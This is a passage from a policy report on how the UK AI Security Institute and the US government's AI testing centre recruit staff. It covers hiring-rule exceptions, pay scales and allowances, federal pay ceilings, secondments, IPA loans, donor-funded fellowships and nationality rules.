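The rules that slow hiring are also meant to prevent political favouritism. Civil Service World's *Appointments row* described a dispute over people with links to the Labour Party who took civil service jobs under exceptions to those rules shortly after Labour won the 2024 general election. The first civil service commissioner, Gisela Stuart, ordered a review of the exceptions that departments had approved themselves that July and August.

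An exception to the hiring rules that lets a government recruit a scarce researcher can also be used to hire a minister's friend, and the public can't easily tell the two apart. AISI and the US centre also depend on other people trusting their test results. In 2024, NIST staff who objected to Paul Christiano's expected appointment complained partly that managers had rushed it.

Open competition is also fairer to people whom the hiring manager has never met. This matters particularly in AI safety, a small field in which many of the leading people have worked together or share funders. Although technical interviews will identify a candidate who cannot do the work, they don't help someone who is as good as the person hired but never heard about the job. In the United States, direct hire also removes an advantage that Congress gave to veterans.

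Kate Owen, who runs the Commission, replied in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* that the civil service sometimes needs skills it does not have, such as those of AI specialists and the staff of the Covid test-and-trace scheme. She added that people who join by exception must follow the same code of impartiality as other civil servants, and that departments must check their backgrounds.

Ordinary competitions are also not especially good at bringing in outsiders, such as people from AI companies. In the 166 senior competitions that commissioners chaired in the year to March 2025, existing civil servants won 74% of the appointments. Most of these were for directors, who need to know how government works, so the figure may be weak evidence about hiring engineers.

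The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) found 550 exceptions in the two months, about half the usual number, and only two breaches of the rules, both minor failures of record-keeping. It was more critical of the length of the appointments, because some departments had used the full two years without explaining why they could not hold an open competition sooner. The review is limited evidence that the safeguards work, since it relied on what departments chose to report, and the Commission said it would need more staff to check every exception thoroughly.

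AISI's 15 identical 24-month terms look like the same habit. The Commission agreed to them, and a researcher is unlikely to leave a company for a six-month contract. But Exception 1 exists for urgent or short-lived needs, and AISI has been permanent since November 2023 and will presumably always need a head of testing. AISI is using the exception to deal with a lasting difficulty in recruiting.

The Commission also seldom refuses requests. In the year to March 2025, it turned down eight of 461 and approved 32 in part. Departments may be bringing only strong cases, or dropping weak ones after informal advice, so the low refusal rate doesn't prove that the check is weak, but it means that the real control lies in the conditions and the reports. Anybody can use the published lists to look up who got a job, but not how AISI found that person or who else it considered.

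By March 2026, 52% of departments had fully adopted the review's recommendations and the rest had partly adopted them, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026). The recommendations include recording how the department identified each recruit.

In July 2026, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that DSIT would be broken up and responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. The same Act and exceptions apply there, but the Commission rated DSIT "fair" and the Cabinet Office "needs improvement" in its 2024–25 audits of recruitment practice. The first 24-month terms on the 2025 list end around April 2027. To keep those people, AISI will have to ask the Commission for an extension, make them permanent under Exception 10, or advertise their jobs.

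## Setting the pay

Class approvals and direct-hire authority let managers make offers sooner but don't raise the pay. AISI pays more than the usual civil service rates by adding an allowance to an ordinary salary, which takes its technical staff up to £145,000 a year. The US centre has no such allowance, and its recent adverts offer at most $197,200, the ceiling for most federal employees. At the exchange rate The New York Times used in May 2026, £145,000 is about $195,000, so the two maximums are almost the same.

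### AISI's salary and allowance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts each technical recruit on one of five levels, numbered 3 to 7. The scale below comes from its *Expression of Interest*, an advert open in August 2026. The last column shows the department's pension contribution, calculated as 28.97% of base salary.

| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical talent allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
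|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | About £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | About £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | About £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | About £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | About £21,600 |

The AI Security Institute says on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, that "technical talent allowance" is just civil service terminology. Staff receive the money in their normal pay and can spend it as they like.

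AISI's adverts do not explain why it splits pay into a base salary and an allowance. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, and the extra money at Level 7 is all allowance, which suggests that the two levels share a civil service grade that sets the base. The reason for the split may be that an allowance lets the department pay an engineer more without promoting them to a grade meant for managers or raising the pay of every other official in the same grade. The civil service has a separate pay framework for digital and data specialists, but AISI keeps these jobs outside it because they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

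The split also saves money on pensions. Until the spring of 2026, Level 7 pay consisted of a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, as in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security researcher* advert. The department contributed 28.97% of the base, or about £19,900 a year. If it had contributed on the full £145,000, it would have paid about £42,000. On the current base it contributes about £21,600, still £20,400 less than it would on the full sum.

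The recruit ends up with a smaller pension, because the main civil service scheme pays a retirement income based on pensionable salary, and nearly half of a Level 7 salary isn't pensionable. This may not matter much to a researcher on a 24-month appointment, but it matters a good deal more to someone who might stay for ten years, and AISI presumably wants such people too.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) moved part of the allowance into base salary between April and June 2026. Its *Research Scientist AISI* advert still had the old base salaries in April, and its *Software Engineer* advert had the new ones in June. Base pay rose by 8% to 12%, depending on the level, and the allowance fell by the same number of pounds. A Level 7 recruit gained about £1,700 a year in pension contributions but no extra cash.

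The totals have stayed the same for much longer than that. In April 2024 the AI Safety Institute was already advertising Levels 5 and 6 at £105,000 to £135,000. Prices have risen since, so the same offer is now worth less, while companies have been bidding harder for the same people.

AISI's leaders are paid under a different system. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, an advert from June 2026, gives a salary range of £100,000 to £162,500 for the director, who heads the institute as an equal with the chief research officer. It mentions no technical allowance. The pension contribution on a salary of £100,000 is £28,970, so the whole salary counts towards the pension. A director at the bottom of the range would earn less than the most junior Level 5 researcher and £45,000 less than a Level 7 engineer. At the top of the range, the director would earn £17,500 more than that engineer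 and get more than twice the pension contribution.

### The American ceiling

Each grade of the General Schedule has ten steps, which employees move up with time and acceptable performance. OPM adds a percentage for local pay levels, which is 33.94% in Washington. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) lists starting salaries there of $121,785 for grade 13 and $169,279 for grade 15.

By law, these salaries can't exceed Level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale mostly for the president's senior appointees. Level IV is $197,200 in 2026. An employee at grade 15 reaches that figure at step 6, and steps 7 to 10 pay the same. If the earlier increases continued, step 10 would pay about $220,000.

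NIST has its own system, with five broad bands instead of 15 grades. A manager can set a salary within a wide range and raise it for good performance, without waiting for the employee to climb the steps. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026) has these figures for scientists and engineers in San Francisco, where the US centre has one of its two offices:

- Band III, roughly grades 11 and 12, pays $93,358 to $145,468.
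- Band IV, roughly grades 13 and 14, pays $133,060 to $197,200.
- Band V, equivalent to grade 15, pays $184,950 to $197,200.

The bands help most in the middle of the pay scale. NIST could in principle start a very good engineer near the top of Band IV, while an ordinary agency would probably start the same person at the first step of a grade. The bands don't help at the top, because the law caps pay. In San Francisco, Band V spans only $12,250 and somebody in Band IV can already earn the maximum, so the leadership experience that CAISI required for Band V might add nothing to a recruit's pay there.

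CAISI's adverts follow this scale closely. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), the vacancy described in the previous section, listed $121,785 to $197,200 in February 2026, from the bottom of grade 13 in Washington to the ceiling. Two months earlier, NIST (2025) had advertised a similar job in AI evaluation at $120,579 to $195,200, the same range on the 2025 scale. NIST's *AI Standards Architect* (2026), a job researching and writing guidelines, listed $85,447 to $187,093. These adverts are probably still the best guide to the centre's pay, since none of its teams was hiring at the end of September.

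### Ways past the ceiling

The US government has several ways to pay scarce specialists more. In December 2025, Hinton reminded agencies to consider them for AI staff in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*. Most of these ways to raise pay are subject to another limit.

Special salary rates, for occupations that agencies struggle to fill, help mainly below the top of the pay scale. The Department of Commerce's *Special Pay Tables* (2026), which cover staff outside NIST's own system, stop at the same $197,200. An agency can pay a little more by creating a senior-level or scientific post. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) allows up to $228,000 for these posts, or $209,600 if OPM has not certified the agency's appraisal system.

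An agency can also pay a recruitment incentive, a bonus for a recruit who signs an agreement to stay for a set time. The normal limit is 25% of annual basic pay for each year of the agreement. Under OPM's *Recruitment Incentives* guidance, an agency with a critical need can raise that to 50%, as long as the whole bonus is no more than one year's pay. Agencies needed OPM's permission for the higher rate until 13 February 2026, when OPM's *Final Regulations on Recruitment and Relocation Incentives* let them decide for themselves.

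An engineer on $197,200 who signed up for two years could get a bonus of another $197,200. But a federal employee's total pay in a calendar year, bonuses included, normally can't exceed Level I of the Executive Schedule, which OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) sets at $253,100. The agency could therefore pay only $55,900 of the bonus each year and would have to defer the rest. After two years the engineer would have received $506,200 in salary and bonus, and the government would still owe $85,400.

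The remaining route, critical position pay, raises the salary itself. Congress created it in 1990 for posts that need "expertise of an extremely high level" and are critical to an important mission. An agency has to show that it needs the higher rate to recruit or keep someone exceptionally well qualified, and OPM has to approve the request after consulting the White House budget office. No more than 800 posts across the government can have it at once.

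Agencies have barely used critical position pay. According to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), 15 agencies had permission to use it for 65 posts in 2025, but only 25 people received the higher pay. OPM blamed its own regulations, which normally limited critical pay to Level II of the Executive Schedule, required "exceptional circumstances" for Level I and required the president's signature for anything higher. A new rule removed those conditions on 26 August 2026. Agencies can now routinely ask for up to $253,100, and OPM's director can approve more if the agency supplies evidence of market pay and of its failed attempts to recruit. In *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), OPM's director, Scott Kupor, encouraged agencies to "make full use" of the power.

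| Route | Most it can pay in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule and NIST's bands | $197,200 | Level IV of the Executive Schedule |
| Senior-level or scientific post | $228,000 | Agency needs a certified appraisal system |
| Salary plus recruitment incentive | $253,100 in a year | Agency defers anything above this |
| Critical position pay, ordinary maximum | $253,100 | 800 posts across government |
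| Critical position pay, with the OPM director's approval | No fixed maximum | Evidence of market pay, and the same 800 posts |

President Trump has already approved much higher pay for people working on national security investments. His memorandum of 29 May 2026 allows up to 400 of them to earn up to $400,000, the same as the president's own salary. Kupor (2026), in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals*, wrote that agencies needed financiers, engineers and lawyers to expand supplies of minerals and other strategic goods. The Commerce Department, one of those agencies, could therefore pay somebody $400,000 to negotiate a mining deal while its testers of frontier AI models earn less than half as much.

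Commerce could ask for the same for AI researchers under the August rule, but it would have to find the money, and Kupor told agencies to check that they had it before applying. The New York Times put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $10 million. Paying ten engineers $400,000 each would use 40% of that, before any other staff or computing. The budget may therefore limit CAISI's hiring more than the pay rules do.

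### How much more the companies pay

AI companies generally pay researchers a salary, a bonus and shares. Most published pay figures combine all three, but only the salary is directly comparable with a government salary.

In a typical comparison, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the median pay of software engineers in the industry at over $500,000. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood wrote the paper in March 2026 for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. They took the figure from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from technology workers and usually counts shares and bonuses in its totals. They linked to the site's page on Anthropic, which pays unusually well, so the figure is probably too high for AI companies in general.

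$500,000 is 2.5 times the federal ceiling and 2.6 times AISI's Level 7, or 2.2 times Level 7 with the pension contribution included. Salvador and colleagues do not separate salary from shares, so the gap in cash pay could be much smaller. If, for illustration, shares made up 40% of the package, the engineer's cash pay would be $300,000, about one and a half times what either government can offer a senior engineer.

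The same median is 5 to 5.7 times the pay at AISI's Level 3 and 4.1 times the bottom of CAISI's range for a Member of Technical Staff. For junior staff these ratios are upper limits, since a new engineer presumably earns less than the typical one. The real junior ratios may not be much higher than the ratio for a mid-career engineer.

At the senior end, The New York Times reported that many AISI staff had given up "multimillion-dollar pay packages" at AI companies. If that means at least $2 million a year, the companies were offering at least ten times AISI's maximum. But companies commonly hand over shares in instalments over about four years, and people often quote the total. On those terms, a $2 million package is worth $500,000 a year, about 2.6 times AISI's maximum. The true ratio for AISI's senior researchers could be anywhere between the two, or higher.

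All these ratios use American company pay. Technology companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco, so the gap is probably smaller for a British researcher who does not want to move. The American comparison does apply to somebody like Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads one of AISI's testing teams and chose that job over a technology job in San Francisco.

Salvador and colleagues cite a report of a $1.5 billion package at Meta. No government will match that, but such offers reportedly go to only a few stars and are a poor guide to what a testing team would need to pay.

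Shares account for much of the pay gap at the top, and they also make it hard to measure. According to The New York Times, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. An employee who received $100,000 of shares at the first valuation would hold up to $22.5 million at the second, depending on how many new shares the company had issued to others. Nobody knew in 2023 that the shares would rise this much, and shares in another company might have become worthless. Still, a researcher who moves to government today gives up both the salary and the chance of such a gain, and conflict-of-interest rules may require them to sell shares they already own.

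### The arguments over paying more

Civil servants could object to paying AI researchers more, since other people do difficult jobs for the state too. A Level 7 engineer at AISI earns almost twice the base salary for the post. If the base follows a civil service grade, a policy official at the same grade earns about half as much in the same building. The objection also applies to other publicly funded researchers. In August 2026, The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was advertising research associate posts at £45,505 to £51,465 and senior research associate posts at up to £58,482. AISI's lowest technical level starts at £65,000.

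High pay in one public body can cause resentment, and it can also draw staff from others, which leaves the government as a whole no better off. OPM's guidance expressly allows agencies to use critical pay to hire from each other.

The usual reply is that pay should reflect what it takes to fill a job, and that a policy official of the same grade doesn't have an offer of $500,000. That is fair if the government can show that the offers exist. American law applies this test to critical pay by requiring an agency to prove the need for each post. AISI sets its allowance by level, so researchers without a company offer get it too. AISI's approach is much simpler to run but probably wastes a little money.

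There is little direct evidence on whether the public would accept higher pay. When OPM proposed its new rule on critical pay in April 2026, it received one substantive comment. The writer supported the rule but urged the government to keep the money for "truly critical, high-impact roles". Few people read proposed pay regulations, so this is weak evidence. The political record is slightly better. A Conservative government was offering up to £135,000 at Level 6 in April 2024, and Labour has kept that scale. In the United States, the call for higher AI pay from Salvador and colleagues came from the political right, which has generally wanted to spend less on federal staff.

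The sums are also small by government standards. Even if AISI paid 100 people the largest allowance on its scale, which it doesn't, the cost would be about £7 million a year. The New York Times put the government's total backing for the institute at £360 million. OPM expects the 400 American investment posts to cost at most $58.8 million a year more than they would at the $253,100 limit. A hostile newspaper could still easily attack a handful of very high salaries. AISI publishes its scale, which is a sensible defence.

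The most important question for recruitment is whether pay determines where researchers work. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving both joined AISI for reasons unrelated to pay. Salvador and colleagues, who want higher federal pay, accept that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission, its ideology or the feel of a start-up. AISI has also kept hiring with its pay scale frozen. It grew from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff, although the second figure uses a looser definition.

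A headcount of hires leaves out researchers who wanted the job but couldn't afford to take it, and those who saw the salary and never applied. Low pay selects for dedication, but it also favours people who are young, have few dependants or have already made money from company shares. A government that relied on them would miss many experienced engineers with mortgages.

Money probably matters up to a point. Without its allowance, AISI could offer only a £74,605 base, and few people would leave a company for that. The jump from there to £145,000 probably attracts far more candidates than another £70,000 would. If so, AISI has already made the most useful increase, although inflation is slowly reducing its value. Staff at the American centre can already earn about as much as AISI's. Raising pay there for a few senior people would cost the Commerce Department little and might well help, but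 so might a budget large enough to hire more people at current rates.

Neither AISI nor the US centre publishes a record of who turned its jobs down and why. If Commerce applied for critical pay above $253,100, it would have to tell OPM how it had tried to recruit at the ordinary rates.

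## Borrowing people: secondments, tours of duty and fellowships

A government that can't match a researcher's salary may be able to borrow the researcher from an employer that already pays it. In a secondment, somebody works for the government temporarily but remains an employee of the home organisation. The broader term "tour of duty" means any limited spell in government, usually one to four years, by a person who expects to return to other work. Some of these people are secondees, some take temporary government jobs, and some work in government offices on a charity's payroll.

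### British secondments and fixed-term posts

British departments arrange secondments under Exception 3 to the rule of fair and open competition. The home employer normally keeps paying the secondee, and the department refunds some or all of the cost. Secondees follow the civil service code while in government and return to their employer afterwards.

That employer can be a company. The lawyers on loan to the competition regulator come from private law firms, and the Digital Secondments Programme brings in private-sector staff to work in areas such as AI and data engineering. The Civil Service Commission recorded one senior secondee from that programme in mid-2025, on a six-month loan.

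In principle, then, AISI could borrow an engineer from Google DeepMind. It doesn't seem to have done anything like this at senior pay levels, where the same records list only temporary appointments. One likely reason is that a secondee from an AI company might have to test models built by the company still paying their salary. A temporary appointee has left the company and is an ordinary employee of the department for two years, but may have no job to go back to.

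### Loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The main American route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, federally funded research centres, some non-profits, and state, local and tribal governments. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the agency needs only a written agreement with the employee and their home organisation, and does not need OPM's permission.

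Companies are not eligible for the scheme. Under the regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, even a non-profit qualifies only if it does certain kinds of work, such as offering research or advice to governments. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic would have to leave the company, take a permanent-track job at an eligible organisation and stay there for at least 90 days before that organisation could lend them to the government. The scheme also excludes students with research or teaching assistantships. An American who had paused a PhD, as Nitarshan Rajkumar had, might well not have qualified.

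A loan lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, the borrowed person must spend at least 12 months back at the home organisation before another loan. Either side can end the loan early, and it ends automatically if the person leaves or loses their job at the home organisation.

An agency can structure the loan in two ways. In a "detail", the person stays on the home employer's payroll and keeps its pension and health insurance. In an "appointment", the person becomes a temporary federal employee on a federal salary, which normally starts at the bottom of the pay grade.

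The choice matters for well-paid academics, because a detail lets them keep a salary above the federal ceiling while the agency reimburses the university. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, studied four agencies that it expected to use the scheme often and found that all their incoming loans were details (*Personnel Mobility Program*, 2022).

Federal ethics law applies to borrowed staff in either case. They may not work on a matter in which they or their home employer have a financial interest, and some restrictions continue after they leave. Energy Department officials told GAO that these later restrictions had deterred some candidates. Borrowed staff can lead a project and assign its work, so a borrowed professor could run a set of model tests at the US centre. But OPM says borrowed staff cannot give federal employees their annual ratings or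 discipline them.

The agreement should guarantee that the person can return to their old job, or a comparable one, at the end. OPM also tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent appointments, because the scheme is not meant to help people change careers. The scheme is therefore a poor way to try out future employees.

Agencies rarely use the scheme. Borrowed staff made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at each agency GAO studied, and the Energy Department took on only 70 in five years. Officials said many managers had never heard of it. Nobody knows the government-wide total, because OPM's data were incomplete and OPM rejected GAO's recommendation to fix them.

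### A professor at the US centre for two years

Suppose NIST wants to borrow a computer science professor full-time for two years. The professor earns $240,000 a year, and pension contributions, insurance and other benefits cost the university another $72,000 a year.

NIST and the university first have to divide the cost. OPM's guidance is that whichever organisation benefits more should pay more, but the agency may pay all, some or none. The Energy Department asks home organisations for at least 15% of salary and benefits, and the National Science Foundation asks for 10%. NASA also used to ask for 10%, but it gave up in 2010 because most of the universities it worked with had no money for this. If NIST and the university agreed on the Energy Department's 15%, the split would be:

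| | University pays | NIST pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, per year | $36,000 | $204,000 | $240,000 |
| Benefits, per year | $10,800 | $61,200 | $72,000 |
| Total per year | $46,800 | $265,200 | $312,000 |
| Total for two years | $93,600 | $530,400 | $624,000 |

The university would pay the professor as usual and bill NIST for its share. The professor would still earn $240,000, which is $42,800 more than the federal ceiling. The loan would cost NIST only slightly more than an employee at the ceiling, who would cost about $256,400 a year if benefits also came to 30% of salary.

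Before starting, the professor would go through background and conflict-of-interest checks. During the loan, the professor could not help decide whether NIST should give the university a grant. After two years, they would return to the university unless everyone agreed to an extension.

Real agreements have divided the cost differently. When the White House borrowed Ben Buchanan, an AI policy specialist, from Georgetown University, the university paid his salary and the government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

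Stanford lent the US AI Safety Institute a professor for free. Rob Reich, a political philosopher, joined as a senior adviser in April 2024, on the same day as Paul Christiano. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) said that one of his chief qualifications was probably that he "didn't cost the government anything". By his account, Congress had never funded the institute, which ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. He used his sabbatical for the job. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024), a university programme helped make the leave possible.

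Reich left on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump's inauguration. He had seriously considered staying, but the institute's future was uncertain and he wanted the rest of his sabbatical for other projects. Stanford Impact Labs' *Rob Reich and Gabriel Weintraub Take Leave from Stanford to Advise Governments* had given the planned stay as nine months, so he served about as long as planned.

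Adam Russell, another of the institute's early leaders, came on an IPA loan from the University of Southern California, according to his profile at the university's Information Sciences Institute (*Adam Russell*). So at least two of the seven leaders the government had announced by mid-April 2024 were on loan. Reich described himself as not deeply technical, Russell had a doctorate in social anthropology and worked on the institute's strategy, and neither was there to build tests. The loans quickly gave a poorly funded institute experienced people, but it was still short of machine-learning researchers.

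### Guests, associates and part-time advisers

In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to get involved through ordinary federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements or collaborations with non-profits.

A guest researcher works alongside NIST's staff but is not a NIST employee. The home institution, a sponsor or a grant normally pays, and an agreement sets the length of the visit and the rules for using NIST's facilities. This suits a joint research project, such as an academic's work on better statistics for model tests, more than a confidential test of an unreleased model, where the developer would have to be comfortable with an outsider seeing the results.

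The National Research Council associateships are mainly for researchers who have recently finished a PhD. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, run the competition. At NIST, the winners normally become temporary employees for two years, then leave or apply for another post. At the end of September 2026, the NIST careers page listed the associateships under only one of CAISI's six teams, Applied Systems, which studies how people use AI in real settings. This was the only specific opening on the page. Researchers can apply in February and August.

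Special government employees are temporary federal staff whom an agency expects to need for no more than 130 days in any 365, about half a normal working year. They may work with or without pay and can usually keep an outside job. Some ethics rules are looser for them than for other officials, but they are still banned from working on matters that affect their own finances. The agency can reappoint them at the end of the year. David Sacks, for example, advised President Trump on AI in 2025 on these terms while remaining at his venture capital firm.

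This is one of the few American arrangements that let someone keep a job at an AI company. It could give the US centre a senior adviser for two or three days a week. But testers must be able to keep working on a difficult piece of software for weeks, and an adviser employed by an AI company could not properly test its models or, probably, those of its closest rivals.

### Fellows on a charity's payroll

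Charities also pay people to work in government. The best-known AI programme of this kind is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington. Since 2022 it has placed more than 80 fellows, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, and it planned to place 35 more in 2026, according to one of its job adverts.

Fellows train part-time for about three months and then look for a host, which may be a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. For the 2027 group, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Horizon pays the fellows, and the host directs their work. Junior fellows serve for six months and can go only to think tanks. The others serve for a year, with a possible second.

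More than 90% of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. That is a good result for a programme meant to start careers. However, "policy" presumably includes think tanks, so the share working for the government may be much lower.

In 2026 Horizon also began recruiting for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people, some of whom may have tested models, in executive branch offices to work on AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. Horizon, a charity, can therefore pay a senior fellow over $50,000 more than the pay ceiling for most of the federal employees they work alongside.

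Horizon used to be wary of high pay. In 2023 most of its fellows earned $105,000, and its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that higher salaries could attract people who would not later work for government pay. The new programme is for people who can be useful immediately, so that risk may matter less. An agency that wanted to keep a senior fellow would still have to ask them to take a large pay cut.

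TechCongress, another non-profit, places technologists with members and committees of Congress, usually for about a year. It can't supply staff to the US centre, which belongs to the executive branch, but its fellows may work on the laws and budgets that affect the centre.

| Route | Employer | Who pays | Length | Rules | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK secondment | Home organisation | Home organisation, usually with a refund from the department | Up to two years without further approval | Civil service code and home contract | Return to home employer |
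| UK fixed-term post at AISI | Department | Department | 24 months | Civil service code | Departure, extension or permanent post |
| IPA detail | Home organisation | Any agreed split | Up to two years, plus two | Federal ethics law; home employer's leave and benefits | Return to same or similar job |
| IPA appointment | Federal agency | Federal agency | Up to two years, plus two | Federal employment and ethics rules | Return to same or similar job |
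| NIST guest researcher | Home institution or sponsor | Home institution, sponsor or grant | Set by agreement | Guest agreement and NIST's site rules | Return to other work |
| National Research Council associateship at NIST | NIST | NIST | Normally two years | Federal employment and ethics rules | Departure or application for another post |
| Special government employee | Federal agency | Federal agency, or nobody | Up to 130 days in 365 | Federal ethics law, looser in places | Departure or reappointment |
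| Horizon fellowship | Horizon | Horizon, from donations | Six months for juniors; one year, renewable, for others | Host's rules | Usually a job in policy |
| TechCongress fellowship | TechCongress | TechCongress, from donations | About a year | Congress's ethics rules | Departure or a new job |

### The 2023 dispute over donors

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the donor Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

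Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation each had one of the fellows, although at least one of the three fellows worked mainly on biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

Some critics disliked Open Philanthropy's focus on catastrophic risks from future AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that its network would distract Congress from existing harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought that licensing would protect the few companies able to comply with it.

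Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had an interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

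Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. It described the OpenAI money as a grant for safety work, not an investment. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Zwetsloot later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted specific policy outcomes.

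Some coverage overstated the evidence. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, but Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website. No critic produced an example of a donor instructing a fellow.

A donor does not need to give instructions, however, if a programme tends to attract people who already share the donor's views. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. In Horizon's defence, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that some fellows have publicly criticised apocalyptic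 arguments about AI, and counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That split is decent evidence against party bias, but weak evidence on whether fellows worry more about AI than other experts do.

Ethics law doesn't settle the matter either. When someone is on loan to an agency, it covers the financial interests of their home employer. Here that employer is Horizon, but the shares in an AI company belong to a Horizon donor.

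In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan, whose Georgetown research centre had also depended on Open Philanthropy, said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. In 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

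Skaggs's proposal seems the most useful of the critics' suggestions. An agency could publish the name, funder and duties of every outside fellow at almost no cost, and readers of its work could judge for themselves. Banning fellows from any subject that interests their donors would remove most of the reason for having AI fellows. The offices would still need the expertise, and Zwetsloot pointed out that they might get it from company lobbyists instead. But he did not think fellowships were a lasting answer, because the government needs such people permanently and the programmes are too small.

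### The case for short stays, and their cost

In Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts*, Pat Tamburrino, a former head of personnel at the US Defense Department, made the usual case for tours of duty, arguing that someone who isn't sure about 40 years in federal service may still love the idea of two or three. The US Digital Corps, for early-career technologists, and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, for senior ones, rely on the same appeal. Temporary posts appeal to academics too. Officials at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, told GAO that university researchers liked being able to work on a major federal project without giving up tenure.

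Another argument for temporary appointments is that knowledge of frontier AI dates quickly. Somebody who left a company in 2023 has no first-hand experience of how it trains models in 2026. A testing team that takes in new people every year will probably know more about what companies are doing than one whose members all joined at the start.

One drawback of short appointments is lost time. Suppose each recruit needs three months to become useful and spends the last three handing over work and looking for another job. Three people serving two years each, one after another, would give the government 54 productive months, while one person who stayed all six years would give it 66.

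The knowledge lost when people leave is harder to measure. A test's designer knows which results looked suspicious and why the team dropped an earlier version. Good records preserve some of this, but busy researchers don't write everything down. Knowledge built up over years is especially valuable in posts such as AISI's head of testing, so short terms make more sense for researchers with a particular project.

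Divided loyalty is a problem for people on temporary appointments as well as for secondees. Temporary appointees have no home employer to please, but they may be thinking about their next employer, which for a frontier researcher could easily be a company whose models they test. American ethics law covers officials who are already negotiating for a job, but it can't do much about those who only hope for an offer. The prospect of a job could also encourage rigorous testing, since a company might want to hire the tester who found the worst flaw in its model.

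Permanent staff can have the same hopes, and they can resign at any time. A government that hires a permanent employee instead of someone on a two-year tour may still lose that person after two years, with a month's notice.

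## Clearing recruits: nationality, security vetting and conflicts of interest

Before a recruit can start work at AISI or the US centre, the employer confirms that their nationality allows them to hold the post, checks their background, and deals with any financial interest in the companies whose models they will test. The financial check is hardest on people who recently worked at a successful AI company, and these are often the people a testing team most wants.

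### Nationality

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. This is unusual in the British civil service. The Cabinet Office's *Nationality rules* open about 75% of posts to Commonwealth and European Economic Area nationals and reserve the rest for UK nationals. AISI's non-technical staff have to meet the ordinary civil service requirements.

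AISI does not name the legal basis for its wider policy. It may be the section of the Aliens' Employment Act 1955 titled *Provision for civil employment of aliens*, which lets a minister, with the Treasury's consent, certify a foreigner's employment in a civil post.
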